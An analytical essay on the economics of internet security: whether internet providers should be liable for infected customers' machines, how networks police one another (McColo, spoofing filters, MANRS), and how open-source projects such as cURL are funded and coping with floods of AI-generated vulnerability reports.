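Most of the argument rests on the provider's ability to detect or stop attacks cheaply. Lichtman and Posner compare the provider to a bank that notices unusual payments on a credit card. A provider could look for a continuous stream of messages from a home computer, or for identical code attached to many outgoing e-mails, and then phone the customer, or slow or cut the connection. They say repeatedly that they are not experts on the technology, and they want liability to push the experts to find the best precautions themselves.

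Liability could also help where the provider cannot prevent the harm, because the price of access would reflect that harm. If connections over telephone lines were less secure than cable, for example, they would cost more and some customers would switch to cable. But Lichtman and Posner would not impose liability for this reason alone, because new subscribers also benefit shops and the people they write to. A price that reflected only the harm would keep too many people offline.

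Even when all these conditions hold, liability may be a bad idea. A telephone company could probably deter crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would outweigh the benefit. Imposing liability on any company whose service AI agents pass through would require weighing the same trade-off.

### Why liability for the harm may not be enough

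The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, including any burden the precaution puts on others. It is not necessarily the party at fault.

Suppose an infected computer does $100 of harm to strangers. The owner could clean it for $60 and the provider could do it for $30, so the provider is the least-cost avoider. Without liability, neither acts, because neither suffers the harm. If the owner were liable, the owner would spend $60 to avoid paying $100, unless the owner could pay the provider to do it for less. If the provider were liable, it would clean the computer for $30.

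The provider also fears losing customers. If cleaning the computer carries a 20% chance of driving away a customer worth 400, the expected loss is 80 and the provider's private cost rises to 110. That is more than the damages, so the provider would rather pay them than clean the computer.

| Provider's situation | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 110 | 0 | Nothing |
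| Liable for the harm, but rivals leave infected customers alone | 110 | 100 | Nothing |
| Liable for the harm, and rivals clean up too | 30 | 100 | Cleans up |

The provider's loss of 80 is a transfer to the rival that gains the customer, so society loses only the trouble of switching. For society as a whole, the clean-up still costs 30 and prevents 100 of harm, or 80 on average if customers who leave take the infection with them.

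The last two rows have the same structure as the luggage example, in which each airline did best by doing what the other did. A liable provider has reason to ignore infections if all its rivals ignore them, and to keep cleaning them up if all its rivals are cleaning up too. A duty that binds every provider works like the Dutch providers' agreement to quarantine, because no provider has to act alone. A penalty just above 110 would also work, because each provider would then clean up infections regardless of what its rivals did. Households cannot easily buy their connection from a company abroad, so a national rule would cover most of the relevant rivals.

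### The objections

Some critics reject provider liability on principle. Harper (2005), in *How to regulate the Net?*, considers it wrong to hold people accountable for acts they did not plan, commit or take part in. The American judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned similarly in *Doe v. GTE* (2003), a case about companies that had hosted websites selling secretly filmed videos. He wrote that landlords and delivery firms need not find out what their customers are doing, and that the common law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers.

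Lichtman and Posner reply that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, routinely requires care towards strangers. Drivers must watch out for pedestrians, and a delivery firm might be liable for carrying a package that obviously contains a bomb. On this view, the provider is liable for its own failure to take a reasonable precaution. This argument is persuasive when a provider ignores an infection it could have dealt with cheaply, but much less so when it had no way of finding the infection.

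According to Lichtman and Posner, the most common objection is that liability will make providers too cautious. A provider gains little from any one risky customer, so it may prefer to drop them. Lichtman and Posner answer that sellers in competitive markets generally gain little from one more sale. They think the problem is instead that other people benefit from the customer being online, and nobody counts that benefit.

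Suppose a customer brings the provider a profit of 20 and would pay at most 5 more to stay connected. If cleaning the customer's computer costs 30, a liable provider would disconnect them, even if shops and friends gained 50 from having them online. Lichtman and Posner would solve this with a subsidy, which in this example would have to be more than 5. They argue that immunity is the wrong remedy, just as it would be wrong for a town to attract restaurants by no longer enforcing its health code. They add that malware also drives people offline, and that it harms careful users along with careless ones.

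This deals with the loss of customers better than with wrongful blocking. On blocking, Lichtman and Posner mostly just observe that delaying a few innocent programs does less damage than suppressing speech. But a household that works and banks online has a lot to lose from a mistaken disconnection. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), would therefore require providers to clean infected computers and let them disconnect only customers who refuse to cooperate.

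Privacy is harder to protect. Harper, quoted by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group), predicts that liability would move control from the edges of the network to its centre and make the internet "far more sclerotic". EFF agrees, and expects providers to protect themselves at the expense of subscribers' privacy and freedom. Lichtman and Posner suggest that providers could record the size, duration and timing of messages but not their content, and that the authorities could be required to get a court order to see the records.

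They do not discuss encrypted traffic, which the provider cannot read. Some of their methods would still work, since a provider could see a sudden flood of messages from a home computer, but it could no longer compare attachments. They also worry that liable providers would keep fewer records in order to know less, and propose that the law could penalise a provider for failing to keep adequate ones. But this might make a provider liable for deleting records to protect its customers.

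Liability could also make users less careful, because someone else would pay for their mistakes. Suppose the owner in the example could have prevented the infection by installing an update at a cost of 5. The owner is then the least-cost avoider of the infection, though the provider can still remove it most cheaply. Lichtman and Posner would divide responsibility between user and provider, for instance through comparative negligence, under which each careless party bears part of the loss. They also expect a liable provider to require customers to take basic precautions and to block computers that lack them.

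Moore thinks users can do little to protect themselves, since even a careful person may visit a reputable website that attackers have compromised. But he also cites some evidence that they can reduce their risk. The security company Panda scanned computers and found high-risk malware running on 8.21% of those without antivirus software, but on only 1.64% of those with it. People who install such software are probably more careful in other ways, so it may not account for the whole difference. Still, a fivefold gap is a good reason for users to bear some of the cost.

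Careful customers may also have to pay for careless ones. If 5% of customers need a clean-up at 30 each, spreading the bill over everyone adds 1.50 per customer. Lichtman and Posner expect providers to charge risky users more and give discounts to users who can show that they are safe. But finding out which users are risky may well cost more than adding a small surcharge for everyone. In the example, the public as a whole would still benefit from the surcharge, because each 1.50 prevents 5 of harm.

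Often nobody can trace the harm to a particular machine, or each victim loses too little to justify suing. Lichtman and Posner propose class actions or a lawsuit by the government. Where an attack has passed through several negligent providers, a victim could sue any one of them for the whole amount, and that provider could then recover the others' shares from them. This helps when there are many defendants, but somebody still has to prove how much damage one computer did as part of a botnet of thousands.

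Criminals can route traffic through a country that keeps no records, and Lichtman and Posner accept that this would weaken deterrence. A national rule would still keep some of its value, because domestic providers could watch incoming traffic and press their own subscribers to take precautions.

### Strict liability, negligence, safe harbour and notice

Lichtman and Posner's essay leaves the choice of liability rule open, although Moore describes them as advocates of strict liability. Under strict liability, a provider pays for the harm its customers' machines do, however careful it has been. The choice matters because the same 100 of harm gives a provider different reasons to act under different rules.

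Under strict liability, the provider has to weigh every possible precaution, including those that courts don't know about. A court need not decide what the provider should have done. But the provider also pays for infections it could not have detected, and the rule has to reduce compensation for careless victims so that people still have a reason to protect themselves.

Under a negligence rule, the provider in the example would be liable if it refused to spend 30 to prevent 100 of harm, but not if it missed an undetectable infection. However, a court would need to estimate both figures, and providers have often struggled to estimate their own security costs. Unclear standards could also lead a cautious provider to block more than it should.

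A safe harbour replaces this uncertainty with a list of steps that a provider must take to be immune from liability. This makes compliance easier to check, but providers have little reason to do more than the list requires, and attackers can change their methods before legislators revise it.

A duty to act on notice makes a provider responsible once somebody reports an infection, so the provider need not inspect everyone's traffic. But most infections may go unreported, as the Dutch providers found. A provider may also avoid looking for infections if whatever it finds creates an obligation to act.

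Something similar happened with defamation in the United States. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookshop, because it did not control what users posted. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some posts. Publishers faced much stricter liability, so Prodigy was worse off for removing posts. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith.

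Moore considers a similar rule for malware, which would make clean-up voluntary and protect the providers that attempt it. The rule might reassure nervous legal departments, but the provider in the example would still face a cost of 110 and have no reason to pay it. Moore fears that providers might even do less once the law stated that they had no duty to clean up malware.

Moore proposes that internet providers be required to act once they learn of an infection, with a safe harbour from liability for those that clean it up. The model is American copyright law, under which a service that hosts infringing material can keep its immunity by promptly removing the material after a valid complaint. The duty would begin when another provider or a security researcher reported an infection, or when the provider discovered one itself. The provider could begin with an automatic message, then try quarantine,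 and perhaps finally send a technician. It would not be liable for the harm as long as it documented its efforts and achieved a verified, timely clean-up.

A provider that ignored a report of malware on its network would be liable for the damage or, more simply, for a fixed penalty. Moore compares this penalty to the fixed sums that airlines in Europe owe passengers for cancelled flights. A fixed penalty avoids having to prove what one computer did, but it must be large enough to account for the chance that the provider isn't caught. If the authorities caught one ignored report in four, the penalty would have to exceed 120 to persuade a provider to do a clean-up that cost 30. It would have to exceed 440 if the provider also risked losing customers while its rivals still ignored reports.

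Moore does not expect the provider to bear the whole cost. Government and software companies would pay into a fund, and the customer would pay no more than about $20. Each software company would contribute according to how many infections exploited its products, which would reward companies for selling safer software. The government would pay for infections that no company could be held responsible for, including many that exploited free software. A public database would list the infections and how long providers took to deal with them.

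This division makes more economic sense than making the provider pay for everything, since the provider can clean a computer most cheaply but did not write the faulty software. It depends on accurate reports, because a mistaken one could put an innocent customer in quarantine. The law would therefore have to require some evidence and give customers a quick way to object. It would also have to treat a failure to look for obvious signs of infection as a breach of the provider's duty, or providers would have a reason not to look.

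Lichtman suggests an even lighter duty in a shorter version of the argument, written for a Cato Institute magazine. To deal with copyright infringement, providers could at least deliver warnings to the subscribers whom copyright holders accuse, which copyright holders can rarely do themselves.

### What the law requires of providers

European laws have moved further towards requiring warnings than towards imposing liability. According to European Commission records of a draft law, section 169 of Germany's Telecommunications Act already requires telecoms providers to tell users about disturbances and specific threats, and to pass on warnings from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), when they know which customers are affected and can reach them. A 2026 government bill in the Bundestag would extend these duties to providers of digital services. Under section 168, telecoms providers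 must also report security incidents to the authorities, according to the regulator Bundesnetzagentur, but they can file such a report without telling customers that their computers are infected.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires covered companies, where applicable, to tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do about it. Britain's Communications Act, amended in 2021, requires telecoms providers to take reasonable steps to inform users about a significant risk of a security compromise. Both duties are broader than notifying one customer about an infected laptop, but neither requires anyone to remove the malware.

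The United States has no comparable general federal law requiring internet providers to notify the owners of infected computers. In Japan, providers have contacted owners through joint programmes such as the Cyber Clean Center.

Whether providers may filter traffic is a separate question from whether they are liable for malware. The EU's open internet rules, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, generally forbid providers to block traffic except when necessary to protect the security of the network or of users' devices. German law also allows a provider to redirect or restrict a customer's traffic to deal with a disturbance. Section 230 gives American providers some protection when they block harmful material in good faith. Japan's Telecommunications Business Act protects the secrecy of communications, so a provider there needs a legal justification for inspecting traffic.

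None of this creates a general duty to search all traffic for malware and remove it. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 forbids member states from imposing a general obligation to monitor the information that providers transmit. It also exempts providers from liability for information they merely carry for others, although a court or authority can still order them to end a particular infringement. British law has a similar exemption.

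American courts have gone further in protecting providers. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a subscriber sued the provider for failing to police its service. He claimed that another user had sent him a program that froze his computer, and that he lost five hours and about $400 as a result. A federal appeals court held that the program was "information" from somebody else and that Section 230 therefore barred the claim. Lichtman and Posner call this reasoning dubious. They argue that Congress was worried about providers having to judge what people said, and that a program that shuts down a computer is easier to identify than a defamatory sentence.

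Germany's BSI can also order providers to redirect harmful traffic, which goes further than permitting them to act without imposing a general duty. The 2026 bill in the Bundestag would extend this power to additional central service providers. Under such an order, the state decides when the danger justifies intervention, and providers do not have to inspect everyone's traffic to find it. They still have to do the work, and the power to issue orders does not by itself settle who pays for it.

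## How networks police one another without a law

Lichtman and Posner argue for liability on the assumption that providers otherwise have too little reason to protect strangers. Dourado (2012) replies in *Internet Security without Law* that they overlook the rules networks already enforce on one another. If he is right, liability would add little and might do damage.

The internet consisted of about 41,000 separately run networks when Dourado wrote. Some networks pay others to carry their traffic (transit), while others exchange traffic for free (peering). Dourado cites a survey of 142,210 peering agreements, of which more than 99.5% were informal "handshake" deals. Either side can end such a deal at any time, and each expects the other to take reasonable care to prevent abuse. A network that tolerates abuse can therefore lose a connection it needs without anyone going to court.

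### Complaints, blocklists and disconnection

The mildest sanction is a complaint. Many operators can use a dedicated phone system to reach another network's technical staff by dialling that network's registration number. A call takes a few minutes of a technician's time, and the caller is usually trying to stop an attack on its own network. The complaint carries no penalty of its own, but it works because the other network may need a favour later and may face a harsher sanction if it does nothing.

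A blocklist is a published list of suspect internet addresses from which mail servers can refuse mail. Being listed can be expensive for a provider whose customers send spam. One such provider received 30,000 calls when other networks refused its mail. The penalty is a selective incentive because it falls on networks that let spam out and can end when they stop the spam. The networks that refuse mail lose some legitimate messages, but they also save money. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that cheap early checks at a British provider, including a blocklist, removed 32–56% of spam before it reached the main filter. Refusing mail therefore largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem, although somebody still has to compile the list.

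Disconnection is the harshest sanction, but it also hurts the network that imposes it. A network that stops peering with another loses a free route to the other's customers and may have to pay for a longer one. A company that sells transit loses a paying customer. But milder sanctions may not work on "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. According to Dourado, these hosts can charge up to ten times the normal price, so they can put up with a good deal of trouble as long as they stay online.

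### McColo, November 2008

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. Complaints about it had achieved nothing. Brian Krebs, a *Washington Post* reporter, investigated the company for four months and showed his evidence to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, which connected it to the internet. Both withdrew their services, and McColo went offline on 11 November 2008. A Hurricane Electric spokesman said his company had ended all its connections to McColo within the hour.

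The infected machines could no longer receive instructions, and spam fell immediately. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver it. Other estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the low ones probably came from mail systems that counted only the spam their blocklists had let through. Clayton's data from the British provider, which had about 150,000 customers, confirm the drop. A filter that rejected mail to nonexistent addresses stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection, and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

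The effect lasted about four months. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and that, by the second half of March, Google was measuring as much as before. MessageLabs dated the recovery to February, according to eWeek. The computers were still infected, and the botnets' controllers could look for servers elsewhere. Google's security staff thought spammers were also changing their methods so that no single disconnection could hurt them as much again.

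McColo came back online for a few hours, and its botnets resumed sending spam until the carrier Telia cancelled the route. Disconnection is a weakest-link defence, because one company willing to sell access can undo it. A blocklist, by contrast, protects each mail server that uses it, whatever other servers do.

Dourado writes that McColo's two suppliers had little choice, because their own peers might otherwise have disconnected them. But he cites no such threat, and the prospect of appearing in the *Washington Post* as suppliers to criminals could explain their decision just as well. Cutting the connection also cost little compared with the four-month investigation that preceded it, which the newspaper paid for because it wanted the story. Networks can't count on an outsider to fund an investigation whenever one of them misbehaves.

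### Would liability make things worse?

Dourado prefers this informal system to lawsuits partly because it adapts quickly. Until 2007, botnets took orders from central servers, so careful networks shut those servers down. The Storm worm then created a botnet without a central server, which made shutting servers down less useful and warning infected customers more important. Peers can change what they expect of one another in weeks, while a court's standard of care might lag behind.

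Dourado also expects providers to share less information if it could become evidence against them in a liability suit. Informal enforcement works across borders more easily than national law does, and many networks are too small to pay damages. If a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of several negligent providers, as Lichtman and Posner suggest, a rich network would avoid connecting to poor ones for fear of paying for their mistakes. Dourado concludes that liability would displace the informal system, so a country could not add one to the other.

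These arguments are stronger against open-ended damages than against Moore's proposal of a fixed penalty for ignoring a report, which would not make one network pay for another's failures. Dourado's estimate that recording subscribers' traffic could cost $20 billion in storage assumes that providers keep a full year of the world's traffic. Lichtman and Posner would accept records without message content, which would take up far less space.

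As evidence that the norms work, Dourado points out that providers pay to notify infected customers although no law makes them. But van Eeten and Bauer, whose interviews he relies on, found that providers did this mainly because of the cost of customers' calls. They later found that providers of similar size differed a hundredfold in infections, which is also hard to reconcile with effective enforcement by peers. Dourado claims only that the system is probably better than a liability regime, and he accepts that nobody can compare the two directly because no such regime exists.

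### Forged addresses, a harder test

Spam and criminal servers have addresses that others can report or block, but some attackers hide theirs. Every packet, the small unit in which the internet carries data, contains a destination address and a source address. The sender fills in both, and routers normally need only the destination to deliver the packet. A computer can therefore give somebody else's address as the source, which is called spoofing.

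Attackers use spoofing to amplify denial-of-service attacks. The attacker gives the victim's address as the source of a short request and sends it to a server that answers anyone, such as one that looks up website addresses. The server sends its much longer answer to the victim. If a 60-byte request produced a 3,000-byte answer, an attacker sending 100 megabits per second could direct 5 gigabits per second at the victim. The victim would see traffic from the servers and have no easy way to find out which network the requests came from.

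The attacker's own provider can block packets with forged source addresses, because it knows which addresses it has assigned to each customer and can drop packets that carry any other. Engineers call this source address validation, and it has been standard advice since 2000. As Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) explain in *SAVing the Internet*, the operator bears the cost while the benefits go to the rest of the internet. Filtering stops a network's own customers from attacking others with forged packets, but it does not protect the network from forged packets sent from networks that do not filter.

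Filtering can also block legitimate traffic. A customer with two providers may send packets through one using addresses that belong to the other, and a strict filter would drop them. But Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, calculated that 38% of all networks were at the edge of the internet and had only one provider, which could filter their traffic safely. Of the 438 such networks with recent tests, 21.5% still let forged packets out, almost the same share as among networks in general. Technical difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that forged packets go unfiltered.

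Incentives don't fully explain why some networks fail to filter traffic. A network can also block packets that arrive from outside but carry a source address from inside. This protects the network itself, because its computers often trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Luckie and colleagues found that 67% of the networks they tested failed to block such packets in at least one place, a much higher failure rate than for the filtering that protects others. Some operators evidently neglect their own protection too, so a better incentive might not be enough.

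### How many networks filter

Nobody can check from outside whether a network filters out forged packets, so the Spoofer project, run by the research group CAIDA in San Diego, relies on volunteers. They install a program that tries to send forged packets from their own network. If the packets reach the project's servers, the network has let them out.

The table's figures for the first two periods come from Luckie and colleagues. Those for the third are calculated from the counts in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, which cover the latest year of tests. IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer systems of internet addresses. The IPv4 figures leave out tests from behind a router that shares one address among several devices, because such routers often rewrite forged addresses, which hides whether the provider would block them.

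| Share that let forged packets out | One week in May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 networks | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26% |
| IPv4 address blocks | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15% |
| IPv6 networks | no figure | 32.1% | 29% |
| IPv6 address blocks | no figure | 12.3% | 17% |

A network counts as leaking if any of its tested address blocks leaks, so more testing tends to raise the figures for networks. The figures for blocks are less sensitive to this, and they show no progress since 2019. The volunteers are not a random sample, and who takes part changes from year to year, so small changes in the figures mean little. Still, at least a fifth of tested networks have leaked in every period, even though the advice to filter is more than 25 years old.

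Other methods cannot settle whether networks filter forged source addresses. *Martians Among Us* (2025) finds that a growing number of networks pass on packets with source addresses that are reserved for private use and should never appear on the public internet. But it cautions that these networks may still filter other forged addresses.

### What notifying operators achieved

Between 2016 and 2018 the Spoofer project sent 1,877 private e-mails to networks that had failed its test. After it stopped, networks kept fixing the problem at the same rate, so Luckie and colleagues concluded that the e-mails had made no measurable difference. Public naming looked more promising. After the project began posting monthly lists of failing networks to operators' mailing lists in April 2018, repairs rose from about 11 to 21 a month. Even so, by August 2019 the project had found almost 13 times as many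 unrepaired address blocks as repaired ones.

The project had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the doubling. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 2,320 operators. They detected leaks through faulty devices inside the networks, so they did not depend on volunteers. Some operators received a private message, others heard through their country's computer emergency team or a public mailing list, and a control group received nothing. Some messages mentioned what other operators were doing or appealed to reciprocity.

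None of this clearly worked. In the control group, 112 of 345 operators (32%) appeared to fix the problem. The share was also 32% among operators who received a plain message and among those who received either kind of appeal. Some of these apparent repairs were probably faulty devices that had been switched off, but that should affect all groups about equally. The public mailing lists did slightly better than the control group, and in Brazil the difference was barely statistically significant. Lone and colleagues attach little weight to it because, with so many comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance.

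In a follow-up survey, operators blamed a lack of time and technical expertise, and about half of those who answered said they planned to filter in future. Some may take years. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), a monthly list for the United States and Canada, showed that a network called ACS-INTERNET had been leaking since September 2016. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) recorded a repair, nine and a half years after the first failed test. A Dutch network first caught in March 2017 was still leaking in February 2026, according to CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NLNOG for Feb 2026* (2026).

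### Do members of MANRS do better?

Networks can also publicly promise to filter. The Internet Society, a non-profit, launched MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security) in 2014. By August 2019 it had 205 member organisations, of which 159 had committed to source address validation. MANRS asks new members to submit a Spoofer test of their network.

Luckie and colleagues separated tests that members had probably run themselves from tests that visitors to their networks had probably run. Only 11% of 99 networks leaked in the members' own tests, compared with 25% of 108 networks in the visitors' tests. Among all networks tested in the same way as the second group, 22% leaked, so members did no better than networks in general when visitors probably ran the tests. A network can pass at the point where its engineers run the test and leak somewhere else, perhaps without their knowing. The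 same problem arises with AI developers' safety pledges wherever outsiders cannot check them.

MANRS members have a better record on a different promise, which is to filter the announcements networks make to one another about which addresses they can reach. A false announcement can divert traffic. *Mind Your MANRS*, a study with data up to 2022, found that members blocked invalid announcements more effectively than non-members. But APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023) reports that 25 of the 27 largest carriers among the members did not fully keep this promise, although only about 1.5% of the address space involved was wrongly registered.

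Visibility probably explains part of the difference between the two promises. Announcements spread from network to network, so outsiders can see who passed on a false one, while a forged packet conceals where it came from. But careful networks may be more likely to join MANRS, which would make members look better on announcements even if joining changed nothing.

### Networks too large to exclude

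Networks will leave even a visible violation unpunished if punishing it would hurt them too much. Suppose a network gains 1 unit of value from exchanging traffic with a small hosting company and loses 3 to the company's abuse. It benefits from disconnecting the company. If it gains 500 from a national carrier's traffic and loses 50 to the carrier's abuse, it will stay connected despite the much greater harm, and the carrier knows this. McColo was easy to exclude because few legitimate users needed to reach it.

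CAIDA's list of the networks with the most leaking address blocks in the latest year includes Telecom Egypt (32 of 136 tested blocks), India's BSNL (30 of 63) and Russia's Rostelecom (18 of 247). A foreign network that disconnected one of these carriers would anger its own customers by cutting them off from a large part of a country, while most of the benefit would go to victims elsewhere.

Against large networks, partial sanctions are a more credible threat than cutting off all traffic. Other networks can refuse a carrier's mail and still exchange the rest of its traffic. This works for spam because the receiving server can see which network is delivering it. It doesn't work for packets with forged source addresses, and blocking those addresses can punish their real owners. In April 2019 an attacker scanned the internet with packets forged to look as if they came from large American banks.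 The banks' addresses ended up on blocklists, and customers whose security software relied on those lists could not reach their banks.

Repeated dealings encourage established networks to cooperate, since each will need the others' help again. That incentive is weaker for a criminal host that can close and reopen under another name. To limit forged addresses, networks could make a Spoofer test a condition of peering, which would reveal failures before they exchange traffic. Given what happened with MANRS, they would need to test each network from many points, and the largest carriers could still refuse. Luckie and colleagues put more hope in equipment makers, who could ship routers with filtering already switched on. Operators who lack the time or expertise to set up filtering would then have it unless they did the work to turn it off.

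## Paying to secure software everyone uses

Routers that filter by default would shift work from network operators to equipment makers, who depend on software that other people wrote. Much of that software is open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code, usually for free. Commercial products typically combine their makers' own code with many open-source components. A flaw in one component can therefore expose thousands of products whose makers have never dealt with the people who maintain it.

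### Billions of users, few payers

One such component is cURL, which transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other products. No company owns the project. Some customers buy support contracts, which allow Stenberg and some colleagues to work on it full time. He would like more of the companies that use cURL commercially to pay, but doesn't expect much to change.

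A fix for cURL is close to a pure public good. It is also an example of best-shot security, because one good fix is enough for every user. If a security review of a component like this cost $200,000 and was worth $500 to each of 10,000 companies, it would be worth $5 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone.

### Heartbleed and the money that followed

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the code that much of the web used to encrypt traffic. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, thirteen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all, to a new fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects,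 ran the fund, and OpenSSL was among the first projects it funded.

The essay *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* calls the initiative a stopgap that depended on technology companies' generosity. The essay argues that the money came at moments of crisis and was never enough for such complex code. In 2020 the Linux Foundation set up the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which took over from the initiative.

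Funding that follows disasters rewards the wrong projects. Stenberg admits he is jealous of projects whose terrible bugs brought them attention and then money for engineers. A project that prevented such a bug has no disaster to draw donors' attention, even if its work was more valuable.

### Cheap to find, slow to sort

Finding flaws used to take rare skill, so many projects offered rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who reported them. cURL's programme began in April 2019 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. An outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards.

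AI tools then made it easy to write reports that looked convincing but were wrong. The share of cURL's reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, so its maintainers had to read more than twenty reports for each real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven.

The senders had little reason to be careful. If a report has a 5% chance of earning $1,000, it is worth $50 on average to the sender, who may need only minutes to produce it. A maintainer may then spend hours checking it, at no expense to the sender. A $60 deposit, returned only if the report proved valid, would make sending such a report unprofitable. But Stenberg decided against charging for reports, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee might put off people with real findings. He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 instead.

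The rewards may not have been the whole problem. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw little or no increase in reports over the same period, and Stenberg could not say why cURL was worse off.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that nonsense reports had largely stopped, but that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Around 15–16% now described real vulnerabilities, and many others identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report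 the same flaws. Maintainers still have to read these duplicates, even though they add nothing new.

A good report creates more work for maintainers than a bad one, which they can dismiss. According to Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours or days to assess, and few include a fix. Once maintainers confirm a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. In the 24 October 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg mentions a period with about ten new reports a day. Even at three hours each, ten reports would occupy nearly four people for a full day.

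A bounty pays people to find flaws, which AI has made easier. The bottleneck is now the time maintainers have to deal with the reports. They can't let the reports wait, because attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws.

cURL has responded by limiting what its maintainers do for everyone else. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August so that its maintainers could rest. Krčmář, in *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách, vývojáři chtějí klid*, reports an exception for senders with a paid contract. That exception was a selective incentive, since companies that contributed could still get the maintainers' attention.

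Reports kept coming, and by early October 2026 cURL had a record 24 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to *Daniel's week* of 9 October. Later that month the project decided to handle all reports of low or medium severity in public and to keep only the more serious ones private until it had fixed them. The change was meant to keep the workload manageable, but attackers can now read about the lesser flaws before users have a fix, so the shortage of maintainers puts users at greater risk.

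Outsiders can help if they check their findings first. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, says in a press release that it sent cURL 29 findings in August, of which 28 were valid. It also says it found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in October. Stenberg praises the cooperation in the same release. AISLE gets publicity from this work, which gives it a private reason to supply a public good, but someone at cURL still had to deal with all 29 findings.

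### Cash, credits and access

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These funders belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Alphabet owns both Google and Google DeepMind. OpenSSF and a related programme, Alpha-Omega, manage the money and use it to help maintainers cope with AI-generated security reports. In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said that grants alone would not solve the problem.

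Alpha-Omega's co-founder spoke of bringing help to hundreds of thousands of projects. The $12.5 million would come to $125 each if there were only 100,000. The same money could employ about 60 engineers for a year, assuming each costs $200,000, and that would make a real difference to a few dozen important projects.

It is hard to say how much money would be enough. In 2022 the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF estimated that a plan to secure open-source software would cost about $150 million over two years, twelve times the grants of March 2026. The estimate is not independent, because both organisations would have helped to spend the money. It also predates the flood of AI-generated reports, so the cost may now be higher.

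Other donors give access to their own products. An index entry for OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) mentions $10 million in API grants, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models. The grants accompany Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets selected defenders use a model specialised in security. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities and that Anthropic has not put on general sale. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants, and says Anthropic promised to share what it learns with the rest of the industry. Stenberg, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, says Anthropic also offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation.

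A credit costs the donor less than its face value. If running a model costs 40% of the list price, $10 million in credits costs the donor $4 million. The donor may also gain paying customers later. For a maintainer, a credit is usually worth less than cash because it can't pay a colleague's salary. The exceptions are credits for a restricted model, which a project can't buy at any price, and credits for a model that saves maintainers time by sorting duplicates or drafting fixes. But credits used only to find more flaws would add to the backlog of reports.

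IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, a service for paying customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Premium customers report flaws they have found with advanced AI models, and Red Hat repairs the exact version of the software they use. The investment is 400 times the size of the March grants, but IBM presumably expects to earn it back.

Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, works similarly. Members pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard gives them repaired versions of the affected software before the flaws become public. Chainguard's chief executive said in July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities.

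These arrangements reduce free-riding because a company has to join to get early fixes. Lightwell and Athena also coordinate with the open-source projects, so outsiders should eventually benefit. Until then, non-members run vulnerable software while members already have the fixes. Admitting more members would protect more people sooner, but each new member adds to the risk that news of an unpublished flaw will leak.

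Two other schemes resemble AbuseHUB, the Dutch clearing house for reports of infected computers. The Linux Foundation's Akrites is meant to collect findings from many companies and give projects a shared team to deal with them. The US government's Gold Eagle, launched in July, is supposed to become a clearing house for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Either could spare maintainers some duplicate reports if it has enough staff to check what it receives before passing it on.

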